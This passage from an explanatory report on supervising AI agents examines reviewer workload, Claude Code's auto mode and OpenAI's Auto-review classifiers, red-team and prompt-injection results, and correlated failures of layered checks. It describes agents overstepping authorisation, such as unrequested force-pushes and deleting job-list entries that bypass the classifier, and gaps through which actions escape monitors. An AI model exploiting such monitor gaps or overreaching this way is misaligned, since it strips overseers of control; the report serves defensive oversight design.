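Here u is the share of the available time that the work takes up, and v measures how much review times vary (their standard deviation divided by their average). If v is 1 and reviews take two minutes on average, the average wait is two minutes when reviewers are busy half the time, eight minutes at 80% and 38 minutes at 95%. The formula is only a guide because it treats the reviewers as a single team and assumes requests arrive at random, but planning for about 80% seems sensible. For the retailer, 80% of the available time is 384 minutes of review work.

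Bartolucci and Vivo also show that busy reviewers have a reason to check less even if they aren't tired. Time spent on one request delays all the others, so as the queue grows, it becomes rational to approve anything that looks fairly safe without checking further. This result is also theoretical, but it means that a queue can weaken review well before anyone complains of fatigue.

The retailer can get below 384 minutes by raising a threshold or by changing what the agent is allowed to do. It raises the refund threshold to £80 for goods the warehouse has already scanned back in. This removes 90 requests a day from review, averaging £65 each, which by the earlier calculation cost more to review than the reviews saved. These refunds still need their own daily limit, in case someone finds a way to fake the scan.

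The other changes concern permissions. The agent may now switch a delivery to any address already on the customer's account, which removes 100 requests. It may no longer reply to public reviews of three stars or more, which removes another 20. Staff still review every email to an unfamiliar address because a mistake could be very expensive. The total falls to 350 minutes, or 73% of the time available.

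Narrower permissions may also suit the people who supervise agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

The estimate should include the time spent correcting mistakes. If one approval in 100 leads to 20 minutes of corrections by the same two employees, 190 requests add 38 minutes a day. This raises the total to 388 minutes, or 81%, and uses up the spare time.

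### When too many requests arrive

A product recall or a faulty update can double the number of requests overnight. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If demand exceeds that limit, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. To spot overload early, they suggest tracking how long requests have been waiting, approvals per hour, time spent on each request, how often requests reach staff, and how often staff overrule the agent.

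The limit should apply to hours worked. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a scheme for institutions that review submissions, caps the time reviewers spend. If cases take longer than expected, the institution completes fewer that week rather than having anyone work beyond the cap. A quota of 190 requests would not protect the retailer's employees in the same way, because 190 unusually complicated requests could take all day. Once the eight hours are used up, the remaining requests have to wait until morning, and the agent should tell those customers so. If the software approved them automatically, anyone could avoid review by making a claim late on a busy day.

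*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposed legal framework for agents, would handle a flood of requests by narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope reduces the number of requests. A second approver may be worthwhile for a few very large payments, but otherwise doubles the work when staff are already behind.

### Keeping reviewers alert and skilled

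Even at 73% of their available time, the retailer's two employees would each review 95 requests a day. In Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches the floor at the 65th request, so the last 30 would get very little scrutiny. Four sittings of about 24 requests would avoid this if each break fully restored the reviewer's attention. Nobody has measured whether breaks do that for this kind of work, and the capacity of 25 is also an assumption. The retailer could plant known bad requests early and late in a shift to see whether its staff catch fewer of the late ones.

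In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose several remedies of this kind. They worry that overseeing an automated system gradually erodes the skills the job needs. Someone who only approves refunds gets little practice at investigating a disputed return, and may not notice when the agent has investigated one badly.

They recommend enforced breaks, dividing long tasks into shifts for several people, and rotating reviewers between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. Reviewers would also regularly do the underlying work without AI to maintain their skills. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for people. A third remedy is to separate roles so that nobody gives an approval they benefit from.

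Mitchell and colleagues' position paper tests none of these remedies. For rotation, it cites a 1996 study of how people monitor automated systems, which is relevant but long predates AI agents. It gives no measured effect for practice without AI or for separating roles. Both are plausible, and separating roles may cost little if the company already has someone suitable, but a retailer that adopts either should check whether its reviewers catch more problems.

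If each employee spends one of every ten four-hour review sessions handling returns without the agent to stay in practice, the time available for review falls from 480 to 432 minutes a day. Reviews and corrections would then take up 90% of that time. To get back to 80%, the retailer would have to add almost an hour of staff time a day or remove more requests from the queue.

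## Having an AI model check each action

The retailer's two reviewers can handle about 190 requests a day, while its agent takes 10,000 actions. A supervising model can check many more actions than the reviewers and can block an action before it runs. It doesn't get tired, but every check takes time and costs money, and the model also makes mistakes.

The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic has published the design and several test results, and outside researchers have also measured it. *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as a research preview for team customers, and it is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

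### From request to decision

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to shared code). The agent reads the changed files, tidies one and then tries a force-push, which replaces the history of those changes on the shared server and can erase a colleague's work.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first checks whether the action matches a rule set by the user or the company. The rule may allow the action, refuse it or require a person's approval. If no rule matches, the agent can read files without a check because reading doesn't change anything.

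The edit also skips the check, because the file is inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits so that routine programming doesn't have to wait. The programmer can also review and reverse these edits using version control, software that stores earlier versions of the code. Writes to certain protected locations still need a check.

The force-push goes to the supervising model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. In March 2026 this was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5. The model first acts as a fast filter, answering only yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same material with an instruction to reason carefully, then makes the final decision. This second stage can reuse nearly all of the processing from the first, so it takes less computation than a fresh check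 would.

In the reasoning stage, the model compares the action with more than twenty block rules. These cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The model then takes into account any exceptions and what the user asked for. The rules apply to what a command does, however the agent words it, so if the agent writes and runs a script, the model checks its contents. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. For example, if the user says "Clean up the PR" and the agent tries to force-push, the model should block the force-push because the user didn't mention one.

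Companies can add their own rules in plain language. Anthropic distinguishes soft blocks, which a user can lift by requesting the exact action, from hard blocks, which no request can lift. The retailer might put a soft block on issuing goodwill vouchers and a hard block on sending customer records to an outside address. A hard block still depends on the model recognising the action. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that refuses the action before it reaches the model.

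An agent can also delegate part of its work to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives its task as a user message, so a classifier that looked only at the subagent would treat every task as authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the agent hands it over, each action the subagent takes, and the finished work.

### What the checker receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue, for example, that the user implicitly approved the action.

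It also removes tool results, such as the text of a web page or file, because attackers can plant instructions there. A malicious page may take over the agent, but the page's text doesn't reach the classifier. If the agent then tries to send passwords to an unfamiliar address, the classifier can block the call because nothing in the user's messages supports it. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning to suspicious results before the agent reads them.

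In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

In this design, the classifier often lacks facts it needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never gave that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of jobs or invented it. It also can't look up who owns the job.

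A command can also do more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed, both exactly what the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other updated a database but deleted three of its tables. The paper's system, CAPER, uses a sandbox to find out what a command changes and gives the checker a short report. CAPER blocked both commands, and the agent then completed both tasks safely. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added half a second to each allowed command. The cost rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

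The retailer's software can calculate some of the effects of a refund or an email in advance, even though the retailer can't test either in a sandbox. For example, it can calculate that a refund would bring the total paid back on a £34 order to £68, and pass that figure to the checker.

Anthropic has since given its classifier more facts of this kind. It describes one check for unsaved changes before a command that might discard them, and another for whether code is being sent to a public or private destination. Claude Code collects the information about unsaved changes itself, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

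The retailer can't copy auto mode unchanged, because auto mode treats the user as the person in charge. *Ajar* (2026), an independent study of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction came in the user's message. This makes some sense when a programmer is working on their own code, but the user in the retailer's chat is a customer, who may claim that a manager has already approved a £200 refund. The retailer's checker should treat that claim as unverified and accept authorisation only from company policy and staff. The checker also needs the price, delivery date and earlier refunds from the company's records.

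Removing tool results from what the checker reads also protects a shop less than it protects a programmer, because the shop's attacker may be a customer, and the checker has to read customers' messages.

### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without circumventing the block. After the refused force-push, the agent could add its changes as an ordinary update or ask the programmer. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one extra attempt.

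After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If a run has no user to ask, Anthropic now lets the agent carry on without the blocked action, whereas in March Claude Code ended the run.

These limits suit long programming sessions. The retailer's agent takes about five actions per conversation, so it would never reach twenty blocks and would seldom reach three in a row. The retailer should instead count blocks by customer account and by day, and alert staff when either total is unusually high.

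A user can approve a blocked action, but has to be specific. To allow a force-push, for example, the user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", which the classifier enforces until they lift them. But the classifier rereads those limits from the conversation at each check, so a limit may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A fixed rule avoids this problem.

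Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier doesn't return a usable answer. A retailer that did the same would need staff ready to take over during an outage.

### Results from March 2026

When auto mode launched, Anthropic published results for the fast filter alone and for the full check. The false alarm counts below are calculated as if all 10,000 everyday tool calls were harmless.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
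|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from employees' everyday use | False alarms | 8.5% (about 850) | 0.4% (about 40) |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% (3 or 4) | 17% (about 9) |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% (about 18) | 5.7% (about 57) |

The reasoning stage removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms, but it also raises the miss rate, because it can mistakenly release harmful actions that the filter flagged. It can't offset these misses by catching others, because it doesn't review the actions that the filter allowed.

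At the same rates, the retailer's 10,000 daily actions, 100 of them harmful, would result in 83 correct blocks and about 40 false alarms. The fast filter alone would stop 93 harmful actions but would also block about 840 harmless ones, so nine in ten of its blocks would be wrong. The ten extra misses are probably worth accepting for small refunds. For an action that could expose medical information, the retailer might prefer to send everything the filter flags to a person.

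The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Such overreach may well be harder for a model to detect too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

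The same mistake could easily happen at the retailer. A manager writes "do whatever it takes to keep her happy" in the notes on a complaint, and the agent offers the customer a £200 voucher. The checker might recognise that the voucher is too large and still accept the note as approval. The retailer can avoid this particular error by having managers enter the approved amount as a number in a form, so that ordinary software can compare it with the amount in the tool call.

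### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic had two outside organisations attack auto mode before making it the default in August. The results below come from Anthropic's account of those attacks.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real programming sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it the extra facts about the project. Apollo then tested the classifier again, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. On those, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

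The improvement on unseen attacks is the better evidence, because the overall figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the unseen set had also started at 12%, the changes would have left it at nearly 8%, so the two results are close. But Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false alarms, so it's hard to judge how much the classifier improved overall.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. This left the classifier with almost nothing to stop, so the test gives much more evidence about the models than about the classifier.

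Zero successes in 720 attempts also doesn't rule out a true success rate as high as about 0.4%, even if the attempts were independent. They were repeats of 72 scenarios, so the uncertainty is larger, and a new kind of attack could do better than any that were tested. In late August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger of a successful attack on auto mode.

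### Deliberately ambiguous tasks

Most requests to an agent are honest but can still be unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested how auto mode handled such requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in four areas: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they covered and how serious a mistake would be. One request was to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belonged to other people or tickets.

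The researchers ran each request once in an isolated environment with simulated tools, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ownership, ticket number and location determined which items the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 changes, and auto mode allowed most of the harmful ones.

| Changes attempted | Harmful changes allowed | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
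| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The design had a gap because Claude Code didn't send edits to files in the project folder to the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes deleted an entry from the job list, a file in that folder, which had the same effect. The agent used the tool that was available and wasn't trying to avoid the check. In the file-deletion tasks, edits accounted for 49 of the 78 misses.

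Version control is a weak safeguard because an edit to a live list of jobs may take effect before anyone reviews it. The simulated environment probably made the problem more common by leaving the agent without some of the expected commands. But companies store live settings in ordinary files, and Anthropic's current documentation still exempts most edits inside the project. The retailer would have the same gap if its checker examined calls to the refund tool but not the agent's edits to a spreadsheet that another program used to pay refunds.

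The classifier missed 70% of the harmful actions it did examine, so the results would probably have been poor even if auto mode had sent it every edit. It also missed a larger share when a request named a single item (94%) than when the request covered many (78%), though Ji and colleagues found that the mix of tasks explained part of this difference. They suggest that the classifier is more likely to flag large batches but doesn't check whether the user may change a particular item. It can't easily check this because Anthropic has removed the tool results that would show who owns each item.

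The classifier was stricter when a mistake would have affected live systems. Misses fell from 88% to 75%, but false alarms rose from 9% to 35%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks. With auto mode, this rate rose only for restarting services, from 43.8% to 59.4%. It didn't change for deleting branches or cancelling jobs, and it fell from 21.9% to 18.8% for deleting stored files.

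An AI model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The researchers tested one agent model in April, before Anthropic moved to a newer classifier and gave it more information, so current figures may differ.

### Why the miss rates differ

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17%. Miss rates depend heavily on which harmful actions are in the test. Anthropic's August post describes an agent that tried to shut down about 2,000 machines' worth of processes, which a checker can recognise as dangerous from the command alone. But a command that cancels job 4819 when the user meant 4812 looks legitimate, and the checker needs more information about the two jobs to catch the mistake.

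These results measure different things. The 81% covers every harmful change the agent attempted, including those that never reached the classifier, so it is the rate a user would experience in that test. The 70% measures the classifier's own judgement. The Trajectory Labs result counts an attack as failed if the agent ignores it, even when the classifier does nothing.

Unclear requests also cause trouble outside benchmarks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) built 69 similar tasks from technical sources and documented incidents, including the accidental deletion of a live database at the software company GitLab in 2017.

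The retailer's most likely errors are more like Ji and colleagues' cases than a mass shutdown. A refund to the wrong J. Patel is otherwise an ordinary refund, so the retailer shouldn't rely on a supervising model to catch it. The proxy can check for this error without any judgement by comparing the account number in the tool call with the one in the conversation. The model is more useful when the facts are clear but the decision depends on language, such as whether a customer has accepted store credit instead of a refund.

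### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar check. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. If it needs to go beyond those limits, it asks for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends those requests to a separate reviewing agent instead of a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox already permitted 9,280 of them, and the reviewing agent examined the other 720. It approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

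| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the check | Reading, and most edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Information for the checker | User's messages, tool calls and some facts about the project | User's messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible updates |
| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
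| What happens at the limit | The user approves actions again | The agent's current turn stops |
| Published miss rate for overreach | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

Auto-review's checker receives tool results and can look up missing facts as long as it doesn't change anything, so it has a better chance of finding out who owns a job. But it is also more exposed to text planted by an attacker and to the agent's own account of its work, though it doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested the two designs with the same underlying model, so it is unclear which is better.

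OpenAI reports that, in a sample from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. This suggests that the check rarely rejects requests that users accept, but users may have been wrong to approve some of them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

On synthetic prompt injections, Auto-review refused 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. In another test, Auto-review caught 96.1% of harmful runs, but a run counted as caught if Auto-review would have refused any one of its actions, which is easier than refusing every harmful action.

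Trajectory Labs' test is a more useful measure of what Auto-review adds, because OpenAI's model was easier to attack than Anthropic's. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with no check and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. The test is limited as a comparison between the companies because Anthropic paid for it, Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of either company's, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

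OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and the company says Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. A model that hid its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or cause damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. Auto mode has the same gap, so a live list of jobs in a folder that Codex may edit would probably be as vulnerable as it would be under auto mode.

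When a checker receives too many routine requests, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox first. A company can add one working folder or allow one exact command, rather than allowing every command that starts with "python". The retailer has already made a similar change for saved delivery addresses.

### Products sold as "guardian agents"

Companies can buy a checker instead of building one, often under the name "guardian agent". The research firm Gartner says guardian agents "supervise AI agents, helping ensure agent actions align with goals and boundaries" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). That definition covers auto mode, but also products that never block anything.

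Deloitte lists Gartner's three types. Monitors record what agents do so that a person or another AI system can follow up. Reviewers check the content that agents produce for accuracy and acceptable use. Protectors change or block actions while the agent is working. Only a protector can do the job of a supervising model. If a retailer bought a monitor to stop bad refunds, it would learn about them only after they had been paid.

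Gartner published its first market guide to these products in February 2026. Cato Networks, a security vendor, says the guide covers products that trace what agents do, evaluate them continuously, and inspect them and enforce rules while they run. Cato also says that companies should favour products that are independent of the platform running the agent. An independent product may help if the platform's own check has a gap, but it still has to receive every action. If it connects only to the refund tool, it won't detect an edit to the payment spreadsheet.

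Vendors cite the guide in their marketing, although The Hacker News notes that a Gartner market guide doesn't rate the vendors in it. Gartner (2025) has predicted that guardian agents will make up at least 10% to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. That is a sales forecast, not evidence that a particular product catches more harmful actions than auto mode or Auto-review, which at least have published miss rates.

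The retailer can ask a vendor to run the product in shadow mode on 1,000 of the retailer's past actions, including some known bad refunds. The retailer should find out which actions the product didn't receive, which it judged wrongly, and what happens to a refund if the product takes too long to answer.

DTEX's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026) quotes Gartner's advice to "Guard the Guardians themselves". A guardian that only blocks refunds can delay honest customers if it fails or an attacker misleads it. One that can also issue refunds or change permissions could cause the same losses as the agent it supervises, so the retailer should not give it those powers unless the product needs them.

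## Combining the layers

The retailer now has fixed rules, checks on its replies, a supervising model and two reviewers. The number of harmful actions that get past all of them depends on which checks can overrule others and how often they fail on the same actions.

### Blocking and releasing

When any check can block an action, a harmful action gets through only if every check misses it. Suppose a supervising model misses 17% of harmful actions and a reviewer misses 20%. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both will miss 3.4% of harmful actions (0.17 × 0.20). If their errors aren't independent, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 17%, the miss rate of the better check.

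Adding checks increases false alarms, because a harmless action has to pass every one. A model that wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions and a reviewer who wrongly refuses 10% would together stop about 10.4%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured this effect for seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. When each defence ran separately, the strictest refused 39% of a set of harmless prompts, and 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one defence. When all seven ran together, the system refused 83%, because the defences affected one another. A company therefore can't reliably calculate its total false-alarm rate from separate tests.

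When a person reviews the actions a model flags and can release them, the two checks stop a harmful action only if the model flags it and the person refuses it.

Suppose 10 of the retailer's 10,000 daily actions are harmful, a tenth of the number in the earlier examples. For illustration, the supervising model has the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026. On average, it flags 8.3 of the harmful actions and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, or 48 in total. For the table, suppose also that the reviewer wrongly refuses one harmless action in ten and, in the last row, that errors are independent.

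| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Harmful actions that get through | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag blocks | 0 | 1.7 | 40 |
| A reviewer who catches 80% decides on the flags | 48 | 3.4 | 4 |
| A reviewer who catches 13.6% decides on the flags | 48 | 8.9 | 4 |
| Every flag blocks, and a reviewer who catches 80% checks everything else | about 9,950 | 0.3 | about 1,035 |

Letting even a good reviewer decide on flagged actions doubles the number of harmful actions that get through. In return, 36 harmless actions go ahead, or about 22 for each harmful one the reviewer releases. With the weaker reviewer, only about five harmless actions go ahead for each harmful one released. The retailer might accept the good reviewer's ratio for £30 refunds, but it should automatically block a flagged email that could disclose a customer's medical history.

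An 80% catch rate is also ambitious. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers refused 76% of harmful requests with the clearest screen, and Yan's participants refused 54% of the overreach that an AI model had passed to them. At 54%, about 5.5 of the retailer's 10 harmful actions would get through. The arrangement in the last row would miss the fewest harmful actions, but it would send 9,950 requests a day to the retailer's two reviewers, who can handle about 190.

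A guardrail's published miss rate can depend on whether escalating a dangerous action to a person counts as catching it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested four AI models and a set of 174 fixed rules on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. One model escalated 47 of the 560 to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every escalation counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. If a reviewer refused 80% of the escalated actions, the miss rate would be about 3.1%. Buyers comparing products therefore need to know how each vendor counted escalations.

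### People and a model on the same commands

In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 testers and a model judged the same dangerous commands, which gives some evidence on whether their errors are independent. Anthropic didn't publish a comparison of those errors, but its counts are enough to calculate one.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
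| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the model blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. 110 commands got past both the testers and the model, compared with about 100 expected if their misses were independent. If each command were a separate trial, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both people and the model.

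If the testers could have vetoed commands that the model allowed, the miss rate would have fallen only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Even if their errors had been fully independent of the model's, it would have fallen only to 9.5%, so the testers' low catch rate limited the gain more than the overlap in errors did. If the testers could instead have released commands that the model blocked, the two together would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13%.

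These calculations combine verdicts that were collected separately, and nobody tested the combined arrangements themselves. The testers didn't see the model's verdict, and a warning might have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If the 116 that the model allowed were mostly copies of two or three commands, the evidence of overlap would be much weaker than the 1% figure suggests. The experiment covered only clearly dangerous programming commands, so the overlap for refunds could be larger or smaller.

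### What a second AI model adds

The retailer might buy a second supervising model to catch what the first one misses. Yang's results suggest that this would help much less than the models' separate miss rates imply. Two of the AI models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both models, but 5.2% did. The fixed rules missed 13.4%. Combined with one of the models, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. These figures count escalations as catches.

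Yang converts such results into a number of effective layers:

```
effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate)
```

The average is the geometric mean of the checks' own miss rates (for two checks, the square root of their product). The two models had a combined miss rate of 0.052 and an average miss rate of 0.105, so they were worth ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. The result would be 2 if their errors were independent, and 1 if they had equal miss rates and always failed together. When escalations are counted as misses, any two AI models were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and one model were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Of the 560 dangerous actions, 19 were missed by all four models, and adding the rules reduced that to two.

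Combining models from different companies didn't help much. Pairs made up of a DeepSeek model and one of the other models were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairs from a single company.

Two earlier studies help explain this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

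That measure doesn't translate directly to a check that only allows or blocks, because such a check can miss a harmful action in only one way, by allowing it. But it does suggest that models from different companies have learned many of the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that, like kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. As models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike. The study also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If approving actions works like grading answers, which the study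 didn't test, a supervising model may be too lenient towards an agent built on a similar model.

The models in both studies are now old, but newer work has found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.56 among leading models from three providers, which made three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten openly available models had a correlation of only 0.18 and were equivalent to about 3.75 independent judges, though they were individually less accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In both newer studies, the models judged written answers rather than agents' actions.

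The retailer would therefore probably gain more from a good set of fixed rules than from a second model, but the rules have to cover its business. Yang's rules missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions involving cloud services, which they weren't written for. Even if its errors are independent of another check's, a check with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other check misses.

A check's own miss rate is also a poor guide to how much it adds to the other checks. An extra set of cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting escalations as misses), but caught nothing that any group of three models had missed. The retailer should test a proposed check on the harmful actions that get past its existing checks.

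Yang wrote the software whose rules did well, and his team wrote much of the test. His planned statistical test detected no link between the rules' failures and the models' failures, but that does not establish that they fail independently. On another team's collection of risky code, the results for rules and models fell about halfway between full overlap and independence. No attacker in the study adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

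### Checks that rely on the same information

Checks can also fail together because they receive the same wrong information. Suppose someone at the retailer uploads a draft returns policy that allows refunds for 60 days instead of 28. The agent offers a refund on a 35-day-old kettle, the source check finds support for it in the draft, the supervising model approves it, and the reviewer, whose screen displays "within policy", approves it too. All three checks relied on the same document. Missing information has the same effect. If no check receives the warehouse record, none can detect that a replacement has already been sent.

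Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested a way to design around this. Four small AI models checked proposed payments to suppliers. Each model ran as three separate checkers, making twelve in all: one read the invoice email, one the company's own supplier record and one the supplier's website. An attacker could forge one of these records, or add persuasive text to the agent's explanation of the payment, which all twelve checkers read.

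Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved used a forged record and fooled only the checkers that read that record. This partly follows from the design, since the other checkers never received the forged record. The more informative result is that no text in the shared explanation reliably persuaded a checker to approve a fraud.

A rule that required two approvals based on different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that counted votes was equally safe but blocked 7.4%. Counting votes did worse because an attacker could also plant a false warning that caused many of the small models to refuse a correct payment, whichever record they read, while the two-record rule still needed only two approvals.

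The two-record rule could still fail, because one planted warning left only models that read the same record approving the payment. As a result, no rule based on the twelve models could both stop every fraud and pay every correct invoice under the attacks in the test. Adding a program that compared the payment details with the supplier record solved this, since persuasive text has no effect on it. The payments were synthetic. Nearly all the planted warnings had no effect on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a retailer using one of those might have less of this problem.

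Before refunding a broken kettle, the retailer could require two of three sources to support the claim: the customer's photograph, the delivery company's report and the warehouse scan of the returned item. Having a second model read the customer's message would add little, because a false claim in the message could mislead both models.

### Checks that guard against different harms

Some of the retailer's checks cover different risks, so if one fails, the others can't make up for it. The refund cap limits losses, the promise check catches false offers, and the rule on email addresses protects private data.

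Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give a bound for three protections that must all work:

```
chance that all three work ≥ p1 + p2 + p3 - 2
```

If three protections work 99%, 98% and 97% of the time, all three work at once at least 94% of the time, whether or not their failures are independent. When all three are needed, overlapping failures are better than separate ones because they affect fewer occasions. A company that mistook the protections for backups would multiply their failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3% and conclude that almost nothing could go wrong, when at least one protection could be failing up to 6% of the time.

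Bensalem and colleagues argue that some checks have to be separate because the facts they need become available at different times. In their example, a care robot is instructed to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. One check can compare the plan with the instruction before the robot moves, but only a later check can detect that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. They don't test this design. Similarly, a retailer's refund may fit the policy when the agent proposes it but be wrong an hour later, after the warehouse has sent a replacement. The proxy should therefore check the records again when a person approves a request that has been waiting.

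### Actions that reach no check

An action can also bypass every layer, as the edits to the job list did in Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight places to put a control. The routes include ordinary tool calls, programs the agent starts, direct network connections, scheduled jobs and programs that keep running after the tool call ends.

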